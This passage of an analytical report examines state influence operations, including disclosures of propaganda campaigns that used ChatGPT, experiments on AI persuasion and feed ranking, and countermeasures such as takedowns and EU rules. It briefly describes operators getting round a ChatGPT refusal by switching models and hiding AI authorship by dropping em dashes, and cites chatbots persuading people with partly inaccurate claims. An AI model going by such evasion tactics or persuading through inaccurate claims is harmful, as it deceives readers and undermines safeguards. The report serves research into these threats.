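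X can see logins and devices, so it may well have had good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but it published none of that evidence. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* lists what X left out: who the operators were, how X connected them to China, how many people saw the posts, and what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. X also didn't say when it suspended the accounts. The article's headline describes them as posting "to thousands of followers", but X gave no such figure.

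Darren Linvill, who co-directs a disinformation research centre at Clemson University, searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

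His search covered fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and the other accounts could have done better under different hashtags. But X chose the screenshots, and if it wanted to show a serious threat, it probably wouldn't have picked its weakest examples. X's announcement itself had 3.2 million views by 1 September.

OpenAI had already described the same hashtag in June, and at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). The two disclosures probably describe one campaign. The overlap makes the Chinese origin of the data-centre posts more credible, because OpenAI had separate evidence from the users' prompts and work reports, but it doesn't support X's claim about the rest of the bot farm.

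### How politicians used the disclosure

The announcement came during an argument about whether China was behind local opposition to data centres. In June, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups blamed bots linked to China and other countries. Republicans on a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. As evidence they cited funding links, overlapping messages and "ideological alignment" between foreign-linked actors and American campaign groups, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. Funding can be important evidence if someone traces it to a government. Agreement between two groups about electricity prices does not meet even the first step of the ladder. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reported that Senator Tom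 Cotton also asked the Justice Department to investigate.

After X's post, some people overstated the number or importance of the 200 accounts. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a group that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026), "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," but X had made no such claim about the other accounts. Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, placed the 200 "at the center" of the operation, although they were 0.1% of its accounts. Senator Dave McCormick wrote that China wanted Americans "divided, afraid to build, and dependent".

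Stewart also warned against telling communities that China had duped them, and said some of their concerns were real. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which favours new technology, thought it was an overstatement to say the Chinese Communist Party was driving the debate.

X has a commercial interest in this argument because Musk's AI businesses rely on data centres. The company did not answer Axios' questions for *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), a headline that went well beyond what X had shown. The finding could still be true, but X's interest is a good reason to want the account data, so that someone without that interest can check it.

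### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in Russia. Within a day of the third strike, people on X were claiming that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's far-right AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views in total, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

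The idea behind the claim was reasonable, because accounts that depended on those data centres should have stopped posting when the power went off, which would have shown where their operators were. But the chart that most people shared showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, not account activity. It came from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic, and showed that traffic falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of it comes from Yandex's search crawler, the software that reads web pages for its search engine. One version, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside it but no data about the party.

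Graphika maintains maps of thousands of political communities on social media, so it could count their posts directly:

| AfD-related communities | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1% |

Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks, so a 4% dip is unremarkable. The political groups that had supposedly gone quiet still had their active users, including the most prolific ones. Activity fell most clearly among Russian speakers, some of whom may simply have been cut off from the internet.

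Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart had no platform or source listed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day.

Graphika's figures are strong evidence against a mass disappearance, but they don't rule out Russian-run accounts in these communities. A handful could have vanished without affecting the totals, and a competent operator would probably use servers outside Russia. The maps also belong to Graphika, a company that sells this kind of analysis, so other researchers can't easily repeat the count.

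### Fewer outsiders can check

Independent checks like Linvill's used to be routine. On 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought Twitter, the company gave outside researchers data on six networks that it had traced to China and Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis six days later. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the networks had posted 705,864 tweets about the US midterm elections and that 84% of these got no likes. X's 2026 announcement covered far more accounts but came without the data needed to calculate this percentage.

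Renée DiResta worked at the observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of this kind between 2019 and 2024. They covered networks from Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and from contractors linked to the Pentagon. In her experience, technical data could make a platform confident that a network operated from China without showing who ran it or whether the government was in charge. Outsiders could look across several platforms, and sometimes their evidence didn't support the company's description of a network.

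Researchers have lost several of the tools they used for this work. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and now charges prices few universities can afford. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. They have to apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Stanford let go of most of the staff at its Internet Observatory the same year, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation over claims that it had helped the government censor Americans.

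The US government then closed most of its own units that tracked foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal authority in December 2024, and its successor closed in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the intelligence agencies announced cuts to their own centre that August. The Trump administration argued that such bodies had policed Americans' speech.

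The dispute continued in 2026, when a State Department official, Sarah Rogers, released documents that she said proved the Global Engagement Center had taken part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership involved, replied that the centre had sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. She said the researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and none included a request to remove a post. She is defending her own work, but she linked to the full documents, so readers can check her account.

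The closures probably matter most for the last step of attribution, because a university can't search a server or demand bank records, as American investigators could when they uncovered Meliorator.

### Access under European law

The EU, by contrast, is expanding researchers' access to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

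Under the first, researchers can get public data, such as posts and view counts, if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Charities and other non-profit groups qualify, as do universities. The data would be enough to build a coordination graph.

The second route covers data that only the company can see. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, often Ireland. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

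In principle, someone could request records of which posts a ranking system demoted. The academics who studied TikTok after its American sale didn't have these records. But the rules only cover research on risks within the EU, so they would not have helped with a dispute about American feeds. Login records that could identify an operator are among the hardest to obtain because they are personal data.

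Many of the early results were disputes over whether platforms would hand over data at all. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about Germany's election. X contested the order, and the election took place before the courts settled the matter. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, which often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

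The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its paid blue ticks and advertising archive, and partly over its treatment of researchers. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with software that copies web pages, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X has appealed. The fine can't restore what researchers missed in the meantime, since fake accounts and their posts often disappear within weeks. Linvill could check X's claim in August only because Clemson had saved the posts in January.

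## Do these operations change what people see, think or do?

Most of the influence operations that investigators have caught reached very few people. An operation can reach people without persuading them, or persuade them without changing how they vote, what they post or what their government does. In experiments, AI-written propaganda persuades people who read it, but the most detailed study of a real campaign found no measurable effect on attitudes or votes. The evidence that changing a feed's ranking can change opinions is stronger, so a state may gain more from controlling a platform than from filling it with fake accounts.

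### Six posts from one prompt

A single ChatGPT prompt produced all six Rybar posts, but their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI, which calls the operation "Fish Food", concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

The number of followers doesn't explain the whole gap. The account behind the most-viewed post had about 725 times as many followers as the one behind the least-viewed, but its post got more than 2,600 times as many views. The larger account got one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account. X's ranking may have favoured the larger account, or its followers may have been more active. The texts also differed, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so this isn't a true experiment, but it seems unlikely that wording made much of the difference.

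Engagement can overstate how many outsiders an operation reached. In a Chinese operation called "Nine-emdash Line", OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the operation's other accounts. Operators can also inflate their apparent reach with fake partnerships. OpenAI once placed Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, but the partnerships that had supported the rating later looked fictional.

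In 2024 Ben Nimmo, by then investigating such operations for OpenAI, said that AI could increase the volume of posts and improve translation but didn't solve the problem of distribution, KQED reported. "Fish Food" fits that view. An operator with no audience can either spend time building one or use someone else's.

### Operations that reached real news outlets

Some operators place articles in existing publications to reach those publications' readers. In an operation that OpenAI named "No Bell", a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia produced long articles about African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university library or Norway's national research archive. His photo matched one on the profile of a law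 student in St Petersburg.

The operation's Facebook pages did much worse. One had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four because news sites had published its articles.

The articles don't seem to have needed good writing to get published. The user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A Ghanaian site ran one article from which somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving garbled sentences. A campaign also doesn't need a state behind it to get this far. OpenAI gave the same rating to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader, after regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles.

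OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two more ambitious cases. In the Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but couldn't identify either.

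The outlets differed in how carefully they checked what they published. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles under four of the names. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand. Posts there don't need an editor's approval, so they are much weaker evidence of a breakout than articles an editor accepted.

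The Russian case, "Dark Clark", is the only operation OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Its operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They appear to have controlled a research platform called the Social Research Center through a fake persona, Mia Clark. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for the centre, apparently without knowing they worked for Russians.

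The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, to tell them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

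If the email caused the school event, the operation had a small effect in the physical world, which is one of the criteria for Category Six. The operators claim it did, but they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press reports confirm the event and the politician's reaction, but not why the school held it.

Other fakes drew responses from fact-checkers and officials. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a supposed water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The denial shows that officials thought the rumour worth answering, but not how many people believed it.

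| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | How it reached people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | Writing posts | Accounts with large followings | Top of Three |
| No Bell | Writing articles and posts | African news sites | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polishing articles and pitches | Small and medium outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Writing comments in batches | Social media accounts | Two |
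| Dark Clark | Writing reports to superiors | Hoaxes, recordings and a front organisation | Five |

The operation with the highest rating relied least on AI for its content. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, though OpenAI also saw them create some fake documents and scripts for recordings with it. They may have used other tools that OpenAI couldn't see. AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write text that legitimate outlets found authentic, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago.

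OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The pattern is plausible, but it is partly a result of how the Breakout Scale rates operations. An article in a mainstream outlet is rated Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, and the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions.

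### Does AI-written propaganda persuade its readers?

To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare people who saw a message with similar people who didn't. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) did this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an experiment with 8,221 American adults. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write new articles making the same claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

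| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement with their claims by about 19 percentage points, nearly as much as the original propaganda did. Most of the gap disappeared when a person improved the prompts or discarded drafts that didn't make the intended point. In the later test of DCWeekly's articles, AI-rewritten propaganda was also about as persuasive as the articles it replaced.

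Conversation with an AI model can persuade people more than a fixed text, because the model can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people's views 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message of about 200 words.

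Combining the training and prompting methods that worked best raised the average effect to 15.9 points. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and about 30% of the claims from this most persuasive version were inaccurate. Over a third of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Views of well-known politicians are harder to move. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

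These results make personas that hold conversations, like the MEK-linked agent, more worrying than accounts that only broadcast. But participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so we can't tell from the experiments how persuasive a persona that hides this would be. It might be more persuasive because people take it for a friend, or less so if they become suspicious.

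### From paid readers to a busy feed

Researchers pay participants to read an article or finish a conversation. A propagandist has to get the article in front of people and then hope that they read it:

people persuaded = people who see the post × share who read the article × effect on readers

Suppose 10,000 people see a link to one of GPT-3's articles. If 1% open it and half of those read it properly, an effect of 19 percentage points would persuade about ten of the 50 readers. The opening and reading rates are invented, but they show how an effect that looks large in an experiment can persuade very few of the people who see a link in their feed.

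The effect on each reader would probably be smaller outside the experiment too. Goldstein and colleagues asked people for their opinions right after they read the article, before anyone could contradict it. Several of the claims were about subjects on which few Americans had firm views. In a feed, people see replies, other news and the name of an account they may not trust. They also choose what to read, so an article attacking Ukraine may mostly reach people who already dislike its government.

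Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, found in two experiments with 10,417 people that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot, they estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. This saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest. The researchers also thought that conventional methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

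Models have improved since these experiments, so current ones may persuade better. That would raise the last term in the formula but would do little to raise the first two. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta still considers it an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can increase both their quantity and their quality.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

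The best evidence on a real campaign comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed about 1,500 Americans before and after the election. With the respondents' permission, they also checked which Twitter accounts each person followed to estimate how many posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in that person's feed.

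One percent of the participants accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Most of the exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans, and they were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

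The researchers compared people with more and less exposure and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is strong evidence against Russian tweets having swayed large numbers of voters. It is weaker evidence about the people who saw the most, because one per cent of the sample is about 15 people, far too few to detect anything but a huge effect. The study also covered only Twitter, though Russia ran accounts on Facebook and Instagram too. It didn't test the effect of the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Journalists covered those emails for weeks, so they also reached people with no Russian accounts in their feeds.

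### Experiments that change the feed

Ranking systems determine nearly all of what people see on a platform, while a network of fake accounts adds only a few posts. Several teams have tested the effects of changing the ranking.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The switch changed how much political content those users saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Many people took this result as evidence that ranking has little political influence.

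In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people in the main sample, 24% had been using the chronological feed before the study.

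| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

The figures are in percentage points. All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

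The difference between the two columns may be due to whom people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching back to a chronological feed. This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, since its participants had already spent years with the algorithm. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might also explain part of the result.

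Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a difference of one post in every 40, which few users would notice. The algorithmic feed also had far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%), which users might notice.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others.

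People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in these feelings in the United States. The shift is small for any one person, but the extension produced it in only ten days, without writing any posts.

### What this means for a state that controls a ranking

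None of these experiments involved a government, but the X study shows that a company can shift some political opinions by how it ranks posts. A government that controls the company could presumably do the same on purpose. The study doesn't show that anyone designed the feed to favour conservatives, because a system that promotes whatever gets reactions could favour them unintentionally.

A state that controls a platform's ranking can sway more people than one that relies on fake accounts, because it can reach a larger audience. Suppose a government changes the ranking on an app with 20 million users and shifts the opinion of one in a hundred, or 200,000 people. A fake-account network that reaches 100,000 people could not match this even if it persuaded all of them. The figure of 20 million is realistic, since Yandex's top five news stories had an audience of about that size each day in 2017,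 but the rate of one in a hundred is invented.

Search results can influence people too. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine. By the study's measure, putting pages that favoured one candidate at the top shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias. But most of the American participants were choosing between Australian candidates they knew almost nothing about. The effect would be smaller for familiar politicians.

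It is less clear how well these findings apply to Russia or China. A Russian who saw no protests on Yandex probably didn't see them on state television either, so the ranking may have added little to the effect of other media. But people with few independent sources also have less chance to discover what a ranking left out. In the American study of X, the changes seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, so a feed may be better at strengthening opinions people already lean towards than at reversing them.

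### Intimidation

Some operations only need to reach their target. A person who receives hundreds of threats may stop posting even if nobody else sees the threats, but the operation would look like a failure if judged by views or shares.

The reports on Chinese "cyber special operations" describe many attempts of this kind. In one, operators used a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to spread a false claim that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the same hoax in 2023, which supports the account. In another, more than 50 fake accounts reportedly posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan user on X, sent the user terrorist images in private messages and filed false complaints. The operators also claimed to have published on a website personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI found a site whose logo matched the description.

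Online attacks are more frightening when police can reach the target's family. The ChatGPT user described officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. According to another report, police in China arrested and interrogated a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

The claim that such pressure works rests mostly on the user's own reports, which also said that some dissidents had lost followers. Three of the named targets, including the pro-Taiwan user, were still active on X at the end of November 2025. But this doesn't account for anyone who stopped posting before their name was known, or who never started because they had seen what happened to others.

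### Distrust and overreaction

Influence operations may also make people doubt things that are true. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments show that politicians can exploit the belief that fakes are everywhere, but they don't show that state operations cause that belief.

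Public reactions to an operation can give it more influence than its posts did. OpenAI found no sign that the Chinese posts about data centres had shifted public opinion. Yet one article about them was headlined *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, while its text said the campaigns had gained little traction. A reader who saw only the headline would think China had created an opposition movement. That belief is unfair to residents with real concerns about their electricity bills, and it makes the operators look far more powerful than they were.

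An operation can also affect a country through the official response, even without a measurable effect on voters, and institutions can overreact. Romania's annulment of its election is the largest institutional consequence linked to any of these campaigns. Whether it was an overreaction depends partly on how one weighs the breaches of campaign finance rules.

### Why weak effects don't prove that operations are harmless

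A study can miss an effect large enough to change a close election. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 US election, well under 1% of the votes cast there. A simple percentage from a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a survey of that size could easily miss a shift that small. But it would probably also find no effect if there were none, so a finding of no effect leaves the question uncertain and isn't evidence that Russia decided the election.

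Averages can also hide effects on small groups. If an operation persuades 50 members of a local militia or a party committee, the national average will barely change. Experiments can miss slow changes too, because most last a few minutes or weeks, while some operations repeat the same message for years.

Known operations may also be less effective than typical ones, because careless operators are easier to catch. Once newspapers and politicians repeat a story, it reaches people who never saw the original posts, so researchers have no unexposed group to compare with. The Polish politician who reacted to the school event in Lima, for example, may never have seen a Russian post.

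Platforms could answer some of these questions because they record which posts each user saw. When a platform finds a network, it could compare users who saw its posts with similar users who were almost shown them, and check whether the first group later followed, shared or searched for different things. To learn about opinions or votes, it would also need to survey both groups, ideally with outside researchers who could publish the result even if it embarrassed the company.

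## Which countermeasures work, and what do they put at risk?

Each countermeasure blocks only one method of manipulation. Removing fake accounts doesn't stop a government from giving a platform orders, and publishing the ranking rules doesn't expose a hidden sponsor. The countermeasures with the best evidence make an operation more expensive or easier to detect, but rarely stop it. The riskiest ones let officials or companies decide which political posts people should see less often.

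### Takedowns

Spamouflage has survived years of removals. Graphika first described it in 2019. Google, which calls it Dragonbridge, said it disrupted more than 50,000 instances of the network's activity in 2022 and 65,000 in 2023. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages in August 2023 and linked them to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In spring 2026, Google was still removing thousands of channels a month from what appears to be the same network.

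But the network has rarely found an audience. Of the YouTube channels that Google removed in 2022, 58% had no subscribers. Takedowns probably contributed, since an account that lasts a few weeks can't build a following. But dull videos would also fail to attract subscribers.

Replacing empty accounts is cheap. If a platform removes half of a 1,000-account network every five weeks, the operator needs 500 new accounts each time. At 10 cents per verification and $1.50 of labour per profile, each batch costs $800. An account with 600,000 followers is much harder to replace, so takedowns do the most damage to operations that depend on a few established accounts.

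Takedowns can also force an operation to change its methods. Meta reported in 2024 that Doppelgänger had stopped posting links on Facebook to its imitation newspapers, which had been the main purpose of its posts there. This change is better evidence of success than a count of removals, but the operation continued on X, and it survived after the United States seized 32 of its domains that September.

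The main risk is that platforms will remove legitimate posts and accounts by mistake. Thompson (2026), in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, reports that Meta removed 21 million posts for nudity and sexual content in the second quarter of 2025 and later restored 1.88 million, or 9%. A reviewer can check a picture by looking at it again, but someone whom a platform mistakes for part of a foreign network has to prove that they are real and that nobody is directing them.

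### Verification and location labels

Stricter verification seems to raise the price of an account, since prices are high in countries that require photo identification for SIM cards. It also creates a record of who is behind each account, which a government could demand or hackers could steal. Payment is a poor substitute for identification. The European Commission objected to X's blue ticks because anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were.

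In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes each account is based. Users soon found that some popular pro-Trump accounts appeared to be foreign. X placed MAGA NATION X, with about 392,000 followers, in Eastern Europe, and a fan account for Ivanka Trump, with about a million, in Nigeria. The labels gave the public information that only X could see before. But they don't show who an account's operator works for, and some of these operators may only have wanted a share of X's advertising revenue.

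Some labels were wrong. X almost immediately withdrew a field that showed where someone had created an account, because the data on older accounts was unreliable. X placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland. People accused him of lying about his location, and he responded with a video of himself in Gaza. Travel and VPNs can also produce a false location, and an operator can deliberately create one by connecting through a server in the target country. The labels did not deter the Chinese network that posted about electricity prices in January 2026, about two months after the labels appeared.

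Weibo introduced similar location labels in April 2022. Leo Yang Yang and Yiqing Xu studied comments on 165 leading government and media accounts before and after the change. Users abroad, who were apparently the target, commented as much as before. Users in China became less willing to comment on problems in other provinces, and critical comments fell more than others. This shows that location labels can discourage comments from people they weren't aimed at, though the result may not apply to X, whose users mostly face less danger from their governments.

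### Bans by AI companies

An operator banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can switch to another company's model. The ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi apparently switched after ChatGPT refused to help. An open-weight model may write worse comments, but Musser estimates that an operator needs only one usable draft in four to break even.

Bans do more good when the company publishes what it learned, as OpenAI did with the Chinese "cyber special operations". But if bans lead careful operators to run models on their own computers, investigators will lose this source of evidence. Companies also have to examine private conversations to find these operators, and they could mistakenly ban a campaigner who uses a model to translate posts.

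European regulators are starting to treat chatbots like other large services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, which has an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine. The extra duties apply four months after designation, so OpenAI will soon have to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections. Nobody has a comparable duty when someone runs a copy of a model at home.

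### Exposing hidden payment

Outsiders know what Israel paid Clock Tower X, and what the firm promised in return, because US law requires foreign agents to register. The law depends on people filing honestly, and it didn't reach the German company that distributed the money. Enforcement has also weakened. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

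Other governments have used foreign-agent laws against their critics. Russia adopted one for non-governmental organisations in 2012, extended it to media outlets in 2017, and has used it against human rights groups and independent media. Georgia's ruling party described its 2025 law as a translation of the American one, but opponents fear it will be used as Russia's has been. A narrower law would require proof that a foreign government directed a group's work, since many independent groups accept foreign grants.

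Labels on state media may reduce their reach. Twitter dropped its labels in April 2023, and NewsGuard found that engagement with English-language posts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media rose by 70% over the next 90 days. But Twitter also stopped excluding these accounts from its recommendations at about that time, which may explain most of the increase. Labels are also a weak safeguard if a company's owner can attach them at will. In the same month, Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated", although NPR is editorially independent and gets little of its money from the government.

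Public archives of advertisements show who paid for them, if the entries are correct. The European Commission found that some information in X's archive was wrong, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Archives also miss payments that bypass the platform. Influencers in Romania took money to post about the election on TikTok, which already banned political advertisements. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025, before new transparency rules took effect that October. This removed a route for hidden sponsors, but it also stopped honest campaigns from advertising openly on those platforms.

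### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 34 of the act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires them to assess the risks their services create, both at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the risks include harm to elections and public debate, and companies must consider how their recommendation systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

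The act doesn't prescribe those measures. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend some for elections:

- setting up a team with knowledge of the country and its language, and having measures in place at least one to six months before the election period and for at least a month afterwards
- testing recommendation systems for bias and for how easily outsiders can manipulate them
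- labelling accounts that governments control, including those of EU member states
- letting influencers declare who paid for a political post
- giving less prominence to election disinformation, such as posts that fact-checkers have rated false.

Under the last recommendation, platforms should demote speech that may be legal. Under the guidelines, they should also protect freedom of expression and show that their decisions don't favour particular candidates or views. A platform can follow both recommendations when it removes 27,000 fake accounts, but this is harder when a real candidate's supporters share a misleading post.

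Two further articles deal with ranking. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on a profile of the user.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any company over election risks.

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
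|---|---|---|
| TikTok and the Romanian election | December 2024 | No published finding |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |
| X's blue ticks, advertising archive and data access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, which X has appealed |
| X's recommendation systems and Grok | January 2026 | No published finding |
| Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, December 2026 |

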